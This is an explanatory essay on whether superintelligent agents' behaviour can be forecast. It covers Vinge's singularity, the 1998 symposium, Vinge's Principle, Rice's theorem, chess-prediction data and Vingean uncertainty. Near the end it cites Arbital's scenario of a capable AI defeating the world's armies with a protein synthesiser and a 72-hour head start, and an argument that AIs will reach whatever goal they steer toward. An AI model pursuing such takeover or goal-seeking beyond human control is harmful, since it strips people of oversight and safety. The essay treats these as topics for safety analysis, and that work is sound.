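# Can the Behaviour of Superintelligent Agents Be Forecast?

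## What does it mean to call the future after superintelligence unpredictable?

A superintelligence is an agent that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest, including machine design. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human intellect could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He expected the resulting "intelligence explosion" to leave human minds far behind. Most later writers on the subject have wanted to know how such agents would behave, including whether they would keep the goals their makers gave them or compete with one another, and what would happen to people.

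Some writers think people cannot know anything in advance about a world shaped by minds far more capable than ours. If they are right, nobody can connect a choice made now with its results after superintelligence. A well-known source of this view is Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Vinge stated stronger and weaker versions of it over some twenty-five years, and people who argue about it often have different versions in mind.

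### Vinge's wall

Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He thought that very soon after human-level intelligence was created, things would be different and in some sense unknowable, because the creative impetus would no longer come from us. In a January 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*, he wrote that human history would reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". That article supplies the earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*.

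Vinge gave the fullest statement ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers that "wake up", large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. The technological singularity, in this sense, is the point at which such intelligence appears and earlier ways of extrapolating the future fail. Vinge expected such a sharp break because of speed. Natural selection tests its solutions in the world, whereas humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. Vinge argued that machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

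Readers remember Vinge's remark that writers of "hard" science fiction, the kind that tries to stay within real science, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He was describing a difficulty in his own trade. Novelists extrapolated as diligently as they could and reached a future they could not describe. That point used to lie millions of years off, but now even a story about an interplanetary empire ran into it. This difficulty does not show that nobody can know anything about what lies beyond.

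Elsewhere, though, Vinge did call things past the singularity "completely unknowable". Yet in the 1993 paper he expected it to bring minds that communicate at bandwidths far above speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink their self-awareness to fit the problem at hand.

### The 1998 symposium

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one idea properly, so in 1998 he asked people to criticise Vinge's version. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, thirteen did (including Hanson), and Vinge then replied. There was also an open discussion from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Good, Marvin Minsky and Freeman Dyson were invited but did not comment. The commenters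 included the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the physicist Michael Nielsen and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

The symposium's contributors were not a random sample of informed opinion. Vinge remarked that in earlier conversations people had usually objected that nobody could build a mind equal to a human one. The contributors mostly set that objection aside and instead disputed the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

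Bostrom's first complaint was that different authors, and even the same author at different times, meant different things by "the singularity". He distinguished three claims. Verticality is the claim that technological progress becomes extremely fast, Superintelligence that greater-than-human intelligence comes into existence, and Unpredictability that we cannot foresee what the world will be like afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but some could be true and others false. If only Unpredictability turned out false, we could say either that the singularity happened and Vinge was wrong about its nature, or that it did not happen. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, though one worth settling. Separating the claims also helps in weighing evidence. Evidence that progress is speeding up supports Verticality but not Unpredictability, since a very fast process can still have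 a foreseeable outcome.

Bostrom then pointed out that Unpredictability asserts not only that we know little about the world after the singularity, but also that such knowledge "cannot be had". This is the strong unpredictability claim. The weak claim is only that such a world is harder to understand in advance than past changes were.

Bostrom argued that anyone who really accepted the strong claim of unpredictability would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate how present actions would affect the world beyond it. The science-policy scholars Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argued roughly that people can prepare for the future in general without predicting it accurately, if they have a foundation of knowledge, a capacity to learn from experience, attention to the present and resilient institutions. Bostrom replied in *The Future of Humanity*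 that each of these relies on prediction somewhere. Learning from experience, for example, helps only if past lessons will apply to future situations.

The strong claim implies that nobody could prepare for the future after superintelligence. That would be unwelcome, but the claim might still be true.

Bostrom also objected to building unpredictability into the definition of a singularity. In *Re: Black Goo*, a post to the Extropians list, Bostrom (1997) noted that if a singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, whether one occurs depends on the observer. It would not occur for anyone who found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, however explosive the growth in computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar point to Vinge in person in 1982, as Vinge recalled in an interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*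 (Orban, 2024). Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because the transition would be smooth for a participant and he intended "to ride that curve".

The critic Damien Broderick summarised for the symposium three meanings of "singularity" that Anders Sandberg, another of the thirteen, had found in circulation. In the Transcension, people change by augmentation or uploading into something wholly different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is the moment when the long upward curve of progress begins to slow. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which we can no longer predict or understand much of what goes on, because it gets too weird. (Forecasters use "prediction horizon" more narrowly, for the distance ahead beyond which forecasts of a given quantity do no better than chance or a base rate.) Only the Wall is purely a claim about our knowledge. Sandberg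 worried most about the Transcension, because people tended to end discussions of it by saying that nobody can predict anything about what comes after, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God. Sandberg (2009) later counted nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and observed that Vinge's 1993 essay uses several.

### What Vinge conceded

Vinge's reply opens with a much weaker position than "completely unknowable". He says that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He calls this second, milder claim "still very credible".

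Vinge was unsure of the strong claim that nothing can be known about superhuman minds. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, and Vinge admitted he had no decisive argument against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one, while drawing on extraordinarily good "intuition" from its unconscious machinery. He also thought that if the transition took years, speculating about superhuman minds beforehand was a matter of life and death, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim.

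Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to the question of timing. Most people will grant that our descendants a billion years from now are hard to imagine, but Vinge was suggesting that a change of that size might take a few years. Ten days into the open discussion, Hanson gave up trying to define the concept and wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that big changes will come when we get superhumans. This understates the weak claim a little, because Vinge was also denying a coherent view, that superintelligence will be no harder to foresee than agriculture or the printing press was.

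Vinge still held his view in 2008. In an interview with Orban that year, he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, though he added that the point might be moot if humans became smarter along the way. His 1998 concession was about what he could defend in argument, and it seems to have had less effect on what he believed.

### Singularities and event horizons

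The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* defines a mathematical singularity as a point where an equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving physically useful results. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has such a point at the centre of a black hole. Several critics thought Vinge was predicting that something would become infinite, which Vinge repeatedly denied. Vinge meant the metaphor to convey "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described it as a place where the rules profoundly change and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". On this reading, the comparison supports only the weak claim, because a model's failure shows that another model is needed but leaves open whether anyone can find one.

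Many people know the idea in another form, which the Alignment Forum's *Event Horizon Thesis* defines as the view that superintelligence will lead to a world so alien that it differs in kind, not just in degree, from what earlier technologies brought about. The singularity then hides whatever follows it, as a black hole's event horizon hides whatever has fallen in. The label goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and another of Hanson's thirteen. According to LessWrong contributors, he sorted talk of the singularity into three schools, Accelerating Change (represented by Ray Kurzweil), the Intelligence Explosion (Good) and the Event Horizon (Vinge).

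The 1993 essay, however, mentions neither event horizons nor black holes. The black hole comes from Vinge's *Omni* article of ten years earlier, which compared the singularity with the centre of a black hole, not its edge. The difference matters because general relativity still works at an event horizon. Physicists can calculate what happens to an object that crosses it, though an observer outside receives no signal back. At the centre, the theory breaks down. The unpredictability Vinge described resembles this lack of a theory, not the lack of a signal. Still, he readily accepted the event horizon label in 2008, so the attribution fits his attitude, though not his text.

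### What counts as a forecast

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and gave a standard for what counts as a prediction. A few events, such as tomorrow's sunrise, are near-certain, but prediction usually means assigning unequal probabilities to different possible futures. His example was the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be certain before the vote that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified giving Clinton a very high probability.

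Ruling out some outcomes is also a forecast, even if you still have no idea which of the others will happen. Suppose somebody lists ten ways the world might go and, having no reason to favour any of them, gives each a probability of 10%. If an argument then rules out three, the probability of each of the other seven rises to about 14%.

What counts as "equal probabilities" depends on how one lists the outcomes. Someone who lists only "humanity survives" and "humanity does not" gives survival a probability of 1/2, while someone who divides survival into fifty varieties gives it 50/51. Unequal probabilities are also easy to make up. The sensible reading, which fits the election example, is that a forecaster needs evidence or argument that shifts the probabilities away from those assigned in ignorance.

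Read this way, the standard is easy to meet, so critics need only one justified forecast to refute the strong claim. But a forecast can pass Nielsen's test and still be useless to anyone making a decision, and such a forecast would not refute the weak claim.

### Five things one might forecast

The word "behaviour" covers several things, some harder to foresee than others. A client who hires a lawyer to sell a house cannot guess the wording of the lawyer's next email, which is a single action, but may have a rough idea of the plan, the order in which the lawyer will do the work. The outcome is easier to predict, because the sale will very probably go through. The client also knows some limits on what is possible, for instance that the lawyer cannot attend meetings in two cities at the same hour. Even knowing the lawyer thoroughly would barely help the client predict next year's house prices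 in the town, because those depend on the behaviour of a whole society of buyers, sellers and banks.

Predictions about a superintelligence can have the same five targets. The best-known argument for unpredictability is that a person who could predict exactly what a smarter agent would do would have to be that smart too. This argument applies to single actions and perhaps to plans, but not necessarily to outcomes. The Alignment Forum editors themselves say that someone who could work out what a superintelligence will want could also expect it to probably get it, without knowing how.

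Forecasting an agent's limits requires no knowledge of its mind. Nielsen's example is faster-than-light communication, which relativity makes very unlikely however intelligent the agent is. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if humans can state it and objectively measure success, but he granted that Nielsen had good examples of clear goals that are not attainable.

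The contributors disagreed most about a society of superintelligent agents. Bostrom expected that if there were many independent competitors, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. Nielsen was unsure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, given how badly forecasters do with the present ones. In an essay attached to his reply, Vinge called the post-human era in a sense "beyond human knowing", but he still gave a loose forecast of it. He described billions of networked minds with shifting boundaries between them, competing in a way that lets the losers carry on as participants. He based this on analogies with bacteria, which exchange genes across species, and with business corporations, whose knowledge often outlives them.

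The strong claim is true only if it holds for all five targets. The weak claim can hold to a different degree for each, so a person might reasonably accept it for single actions but doubt it for limits.

### Two ways of making a forecast

One way to forecast is from first principles, which means deriving what will happen from basic laws or axioms, such as those of physics, computation or rational choice theory. For example, we can calculate how long a stone will take to fall to the bottom of a dry well 20 metres deep, even if nobody has dropped a stone down it before. Ignoring air resistance, the time is the square root of twice the depth divided by the acceleration due to gravity, or about two seconds.

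Expert-knowledge forecasting uses the tested theories, regularities and trained judgement of an existing field, without deriving the result from basic laws. For example, a doctor can tell the parents of a child with chickenpox that the blisters will probably crust over within about a week. The doctor bases this on what doctors have learned from many earlier cases, and could not work it out from the chemistry of the virus.

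The boundary between the two kinds of forecasting is not sharp, since physicists learned the law of falling bodies from observation. The two differ in how the forecaster gets from the knowledge to the case in hand. This difference matters for interpreting Vinge's remark that our models must be discarded, because he did not specify which models. Broderick thought that perhaps none of the lessons of human history would offer guidance after the middle of this century, except game theory and the laws of physics. That would leave first-principles forecasting and little else. Yudkowsky, then one of the singularity's keenest advocates, went further, writing that evolution, macroscopic physics and human game theory would all fail as guides. Hanson drew on computer science, neuroscience, animal behaviour and the other sciences of mind, the kind of expert knowledge that Broderick was ready to give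 up. He saw no point beyond which forecasting becomes impossible, only the usual uncertainty.

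## Must we be as intelligent as an agent to predict it?

Vinge's Principle is the argument that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do without being that smart. The idea came from a problem in writing fiction. Vinge wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and when he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky later turned this into a rule. According to *Vinge's Law* on Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI to which Yudkowsky contributed, characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author who knew how such a character would think would have to be that smart too. Vinge's Principle applies the same rule to real agents.

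How much the principle rules out depends on the argument for it. If it ruled out every sort of forecast, neither physics nor expert knowledge would help anyone predict what a superintelligence will do.

### The argument step by step

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the principle into a short proof by contradiction, spelled out below.

1. Suppose that some person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
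2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person. The supposition in step 1 must therefore be false.

Step 2 works only if the person can predict every decision. Someone who predicts nine out of ten of a chess champion's moves can copy those nine, but must find the tenth alone and may lose the game on that move. The proof therefore rules out predicting every decision, but sets no limit on how many a person could predict short of that.

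Yampolskiy's definition fits this reading. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take, even if we know its final goals (those it pursues for their own sake). He adds that we can still make statistical predictions that are better than random, and that we can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between. He concludes that nobody can ever make AI 100% safe, but that people can make it safer because they can make some predictions about the AIs they design.

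So the proof covers single actions, and also plans if a plan includes every step in order, but not outcomes or limits.

### Getting round the premises

The obvious way to predict a chess program's next move is to run the program. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this, since it describes the programmers of a superhuman chess program as giving up only the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". A reader objected there that even this concedes too much, because a person could work through Deep Blue's instructions one at a time with pencil and paper. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined roughly 200 million positions a second. A person who handled one position a second and never slept would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The reader is right that such a person could make the same decisions as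 Deep Blue without being any good at chess, which counts against step 3, but the prediction would arrive years after the move, too late to be useful as a forecast.

A second copy of the program is much faster. If both copies receive the same position, search equally far and use no randomness, they will choose the same move, so a mediocre player who owns a copy can predict every move of the original. This is consistent with the definition in step 4, which compares a superintelligence with unaided people, because the player has help. For a superintelligence, though, this method has two drawbacks. The copy must receive the same information as the original, which is easy in chess but hard for an agent that deals with the whole world. And whoever starts the copy is now running two superintelligences. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for an AI contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy,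 raise a similar problem about any prediction program more complex than the AI it predicts. If that program is itself generally intelligent, somebody has to predict it as well.

People can also recognise good moves that they could not have found. A club player who would never find a five-move checkmate can follow it once somebody plays it out on the board. This does not refute the proof, because a forecaster has to name the move before seeing it, but it helps in practice. If a forecaster can narrow the possibilities to a short list, choosing from the list takes less skill than thinking of the moves. If an agent has to propose its actions before carrying them out, people can judge each one without having predicted it. Neither approach works when a solution depends on facts that no human knows, because nobody would recognise it as a solution.

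Some domains are too simple for the principle to apply. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who has learned the right replies plays as well as any agent can. Such a player may not know which of several equally good squares the opponent will pick, but does know that the game will be a draw. Similarly, computers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces on the board, so a person who can look up those results knows how the game should end, however strong the opponent is. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* points out that even tic-tac-toe stops being simple when it is played against a human being, because the agent might bribe or distract the other player.

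Step 3 also needs the decisions to be difficult. A person who correctly predicts that a superintelligent driver will stop at a red light has not matched the driver's intelligence. Nobody knows how many of a superintelligence's decisions would be this easy to predict, but the proof needs only one unpredictable decision.

### Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility

Yampolskiy also cites two ideas from the theory of computation. Unlike Vinge's Principle, they don't depend on the difference in intelligence between the forecaster and the agent, and would limit a superintelligent forecaster as much as a human one.

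The first goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will halt or run for ever. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops for ever if the checker outputs "halts" and halts if it outputs "runs for ever". The checker would therefore be wrong about that program.

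In 1953 Henry Rice showed that the same problem affects every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program prints the number 7. To find out whether some program P halts, you could write a new program that runs P with its output suppressed and then prints a 7. The new program prints a 7 exactly when P halts, so the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount that Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the same construction in 2021, with "starts hurting people" in place of "prints a 7". They concluded that no single algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether it is safe to run.

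The result concerns methods that must work "for every program", so it leaves open whether we can predict a particular one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that by the same reasoning nobody has a general method for deciding whether a program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. Engineers can do this because they can choose to write a program they are able to analyse. Yampolskiy's summary, that no effective method can decide whether "a program" will show a particular behaviour, is easy to misread as a claim about each individual program.

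Two papers describe further limits to the theorem's reach. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can verify the alignment of every AI that has the full power of a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory). It notes that the theorem covers only what a program does, not how it is written. Anyone can still check, for instance, whether a program's description has at most 100 states. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which proves a related impossibility for software that screens AI agents, accepts that exact evaluation is possible for restricted systems with inputs of fixed length. Such a system has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle all of them could be tested, though there may be far too many in practice.

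Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think Rice's theorem matters for safety. A highly intelligent system can probably simulate any Turing machine if it can use its surroundings as memory, so engineers who want to prove it safe would have to show that it will never cause harm as a result of some arbitrary computation. That is a reasonable demand on a proof, but a probabilistic forecast is a weaker claim, and Rice's theorem does not rule it out.

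Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also have an argument about particular systems. Suppose a fairly simple algorithm could predict with certainty what an intelligent system would decide about harming people. The system could then run the algorithm on itself and know the result of its deliberation before deliberating. They think this is impossible, because the result depends on weighing the reasons, and that process has no shortcut. They defend this premise as intuitively plausible but do not derive it. They also grant that the argument does not rule out predictions that claim only high probability, since people make such predictions about themselves all the time. For example, someone can say with some confidence, without much thought, that there will be no ice cream for dinner.

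They reply that when the stakes are existential, a probability is little use without a provable margin of error. They also cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which they take to mean that any system that controls another must contain a model of it. A good enough model of a superintelligence might be as dangerous as the original. Both points concern whether anyone should build or try to control such a system. Forecasting requires less; for example, most people can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without a working model of either player's mind.

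The second idea is computational irreducibility. Stephen Wolfram suggested that the only way to find out what many processes will do is to go through every step. His main examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black or white cells that all update together at each step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and some of them, including rule 110, produce very complicated behaviour. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* describes the worry that, if computationally irreducible systems are common in nature, physics might be doomed from the outset, and scientists could only build computational models and watch what the models do.

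In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked what happens if you want to know only the large-scale pattern of a cellular automaton. They replaced groups of cells with single cells and looked for a new rule that would govern these. According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), simplifying the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original automaton and then simplifying.

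Rule 90 is an easy example. Under this rule, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. After two ticks, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells two places to its left and right was black at the start. So if you keep every second cell and look at every second tick, you see rule 90 again, with a quarter of the work. Rule 90 has other shortcuts, and nobody considers it irreducible. But Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified automata in all of Wolfram's classes, including rule 110, which they turned into a much simpler system that they could predict.

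Physicists do something similar with gases. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10^25 molecules. Nobody can predict a molecule's path beyond a few collisions, but the temperature and pressure of the air are easy to predict. Simplification discards information, though, and what remains may not be what people want to know. Israeli and Goldenfeld's result therefore shows that forecasting can be possible even when nobody can shortcut the exact steps. It does not establish whether the behaviour of a superintelligence has a simplified description that includes, say, what happens to people.

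### Guessing a stronger player's moves

Chess is a good place to measure how far prediction falls short of perfection. Ratings measure skill precisely, websites record every move of hundreds of millions of games, and machines have been clearly better than people since about 2005. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine neural networks trained to predict a human player's next move. Each network learned from 12 million online games between players at one level, from a rating of 1100 to one of 1900. When Stockfish, a leading chess engine, looked 15 half-moves ahead, the network for 1100-rated players chose the same move 42% of the time, and the one for 1900-rated players 46%. The networks agreed more often with the strongest version of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, matching its moves 57% to 63% of the time, perhaps because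 Maia borrows Leela's network design.

These figures come from models of amateurs rather than from amateurs who were asked to guess an engine's moves. But an amateur's best guess is usually the move that looks best to the amateur, so the figures are a fair estimate of how well amateurs would predict an engine.

Suppose you have a 40% chance of correctly predicting each of the engine's moves in a game where it makes 40. You can expect to get 16 right, far more than if you picked legal moves at random. If each guess is independent, your chance of getting all 40 right is 0.4 to the power of 40, or about 1 in 10^16. Even at 90% a move, you would predict the whole game only about 1.5% of the time, and at 99% you would still fail in about one game out of three. Someone can therefore predict rather well without predicting "precisely and consistently".

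Yampolskiy proposed as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the predicted agent. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) provides data bearing on this. It tested predictors of different strengths on the moves of three groups of human players, with these results.

| Predictor | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
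|---|---|---|---|
| Maia network for 1100-rated players | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia network for 1900-rated players | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Stockfish, 15 half-moves ahead | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |

The weakest network's predictions get less accurate as the players get better, but only by about six percentage points across several hundred points of rating. (A player with a 200-point lead scores roughly 75%.) The network for 1900-rated players is least accurate on the weakest players, whom it should predict well if skill were all that mattered. Stockfish plays far better than everyone in the table, yet it predicts every group less accurately than the weakest network does. Maia predicts human moves well because it was trained on human games, so knowledge of the kind of player helps more than being better at chess. Under Vinge's Principle, perfect prediction requires matching the agent's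 ability, but these results suggest that matching ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for ordinary prediction.

Another reason people cannot be predicted perfectly is that the same person does not always choose the same move in the same position. Newer systems are more accurate than Maia but still not near 100%. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that its model, Allie, predicted 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for Maia. *Matilda* (2026) names Maia-3, which *Chessformer* (2026) introduced, as the most accurate predictor so far.

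Moves are much easier to predict in some chess positions than in others. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every model predicted moves more accurately when the best move was much better than the second best, often because the best move was obvious, such as recapturing a piece. Allie predicted 87% of pawn promotions. If an agent has only one good option, anyone who can see that the others are bad can predict its choice without being as intelligent as the agent.

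### The same move probabilities, opposite expectations

People who cannot predict a chess engine's moves are usually still quite sure who will win. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a capable agent's particular actions but confident of their outcome. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue.

Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you write down a probability for every legal move. If it has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each one 5%. Those probabilities are well calibrated, since a move you give 5% will be played about one time in twenty. Now suppose RandomBlue replaces Deep Blue and picks each move at random according to your probabilities. You would assign the same probabilities to RandomBlue's next move as to Deep Blue's, but you would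 expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

You would also react in opposite ways to a surprising move. If Deep Blue makes a move you gave only a 2% chance, you conclude that it chose the move for a reason you missed, and that your position is worse than you had believed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you conclude that it drew a bad move by chance, and you expect to win sooner.

You can assign the same probabilities to two agents' moves and still expect different results from them. Suppose a safe has a three-digit combination that you don't know. Whether the person opening it is a friend who knows the combination or somebody picking digits at random, you give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. Yet your friend will open the safe, while the person guessing will open it about once in a thousand attempts. The results differ because your friend's choices depend on the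 combination.

Chess, though, has no hidden facts of this kind. Both players see the whole board and know all the rules, and everything that could happen follows from those. Suppose a predictor could work out all of these consequences, and gave Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same probabilities for their moves in every position. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. Every possible game would therefore have the same probability for both, and the predictor would have to give Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same chance of winning. If the predictor also knew Deep Blue's program, its list for each position would give 100% to the move Deep Blue was going to make, and RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue.

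There are far too many possible games for humans to do that multiplication. But we have other evidence that bears directly on who will win, for example Deep Blue's past results and the fact that its makers built it to search for winning moves. We lack the computing power to work out everything that follows from the rules of chess, and this ignorance has the same effect as not knowing the combination of the safe. Outside chess, agents also know ordinary facts that we do not, so both kinds of ignorance can make outcomes easier to predict than actions.

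Yudkowsky worked out the idea in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, by asking what it means for a weak player to believe that Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". The weak player would guess the same next move for both of them, because he can only look for the best move himself and assume that they will find it too. The belief changes only the result he expects. Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

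Readers who commented on the essay doubted that only intelligent agents combine unpredictable steps with a predictable outcome. One mentioned a pinball, which bounces unpredictably but always ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish, but the probabilities of Kasparov's moves are not enough to work out that he will win, because you also need to know that he is trying to. A third gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather. This seems a fair correction. Anything that adjusts its actions to reach a fixed result will combine unpredictable steps with a predictable outcome, and a very intelligent agent would be an extreme case. The third reader also pointed out that we expect Kasparov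 to win because of his track record, which makes this expert-knowledge forecasting rather than a derivation from the laws of physics or the rules of chess.

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares restated the argument in 2025 for readers of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the chess engine Stockfish 17 as an example. Yudkowsky and Soares could not predict its moves, but could easily predict that it would beat them. They argue that as AIs acting in the real world get smarter, it becomes harder to predict exactly what they will do, but easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

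### When the result is predictable

You can use chess ratings to estimate roughly how sure you can be of the result. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. If D is 750, then 10^(750/400) is about 75, and the expected score is 1/76, or about 1.3%. So the player who had one chance in 10^16 of predicting all 40 moves can still expect the engine to take nearly 99% of the points.

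A gap of 750 is realistic going by published ratings. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, puts Leela above 3,600 and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, at 2,833. But engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, and people against people, so the two scales may not be comparable and the 1.3% figure is only an illustration.

We can't predict that a player will win just from knowing that it wants to. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* noted in December 2026 that the vast majority of games between top chess engines end in draws. Both engines try to win, but neither has enough of an edge to do so.

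Resources matter too, and chess lets us measure them unusually cleanly because an engine can start the game without one of its pieces. A knight is usually valued at three pawns and a rook at five. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara, given an extra knight, beat Leela 7–3, mostly in blitz games, which give each player only a few minutes. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the team then switched to a network specialised for handicap games, and in December that version beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, by 9.5–4.5. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who works on the handicap engines, reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Fabiano Caruana, then the world's second-ranked player, lost 8.5–0.5 in blitz with the extra knight in January 2025. According to Kaufman in *Hikaru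 completes trilogy with Leela*, Hikaru Nakamura lost one blitz match 14–2 with an extra knight and another 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook.

Humans playing Leela with extra material do better when they have more time to think. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion aged 60, beat Leela 4.5–3.5 in January 2025 with an extra knight and an hour on the clock, plus 30 seconds a move. VnExpress attributed his wins in the first two games to closed positions with symmetrical pawns, a long-standing weakness of engines. In November 2025 strong amateurs and masters in Jerusalem, with an average rating of 2166, played Leela in 31 games with an extra rook and 90 minutes each. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Kaufman estimated that at these slow speeds Leela is evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 who has an extra rook, or one rated about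 2600 who has an extra knight.

Leela has also played without its queen against opponents missing a knight, with a prize for the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, after which the organisers gave the humans an extra second for each move. Several grandmasters still failed to break even. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finally won 20–14.

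These results should be treated with some caution. Most of the reports come from the people who develop or run the engine. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of its online games, argues that the statistics overstate the engine's strength, because people who start winning regularly tend to stop or switch to a harder handicap, and because opponents copy its fast pace and play worse than usual. The Jerusalem event was a stricter test, with prize money and players gathered in one club, though many of the players were young and probably better than their ratings.

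Still, the matches show that to forecast the outcome, you need to know the agent's goal, and the agent needs a clear advantage in ability over whatever stands in its way and enough resources for that advantage to matter. Yudkowsky's airport example has the same conditions, because you have to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well, knows the city and has a car with petrol in it. A match between two equal engines fails the condition about ability, and Leela playing without its queen against Xiong fails the one about resources.

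Ability can make up for missing resources, which makes the boundary hard to place in advance. For decades almost everyone would have agreed that a master with an extra rook must beat any opponent in a slow game. A forecast of Liang's match in December 2024 based on Navara's win that March would have picked the wrong winner, because the engine, Leela, improved in between. Some of Leela's success comes from extensive practice against imitations of human players, which taught it to exploit human mistakes. Arbital suggests that a sufficiently capable AI might defeat the world's combined armies if it had a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. Handicap chess makes it easier to believe that intelligence can overcome large material disadvantages, but it doesn't show how much intelligence would be needed in war or politics, where nobody knows all the rules.

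### Knowing the goal

Yudkowsky and Soares's restatement takes for granted the remaining condition, that we know the agent's goal. In chess we do know it, because the rules define winning and the engine's makers build the engine to win. But you learn very little from "The AI will reach whatever destination it is steering toward" unless you know the destination. If a stranger who drives very well offers you a lift, you can be confident that the car will get where the stranger wants to go without knowing whether you will catch your plane.

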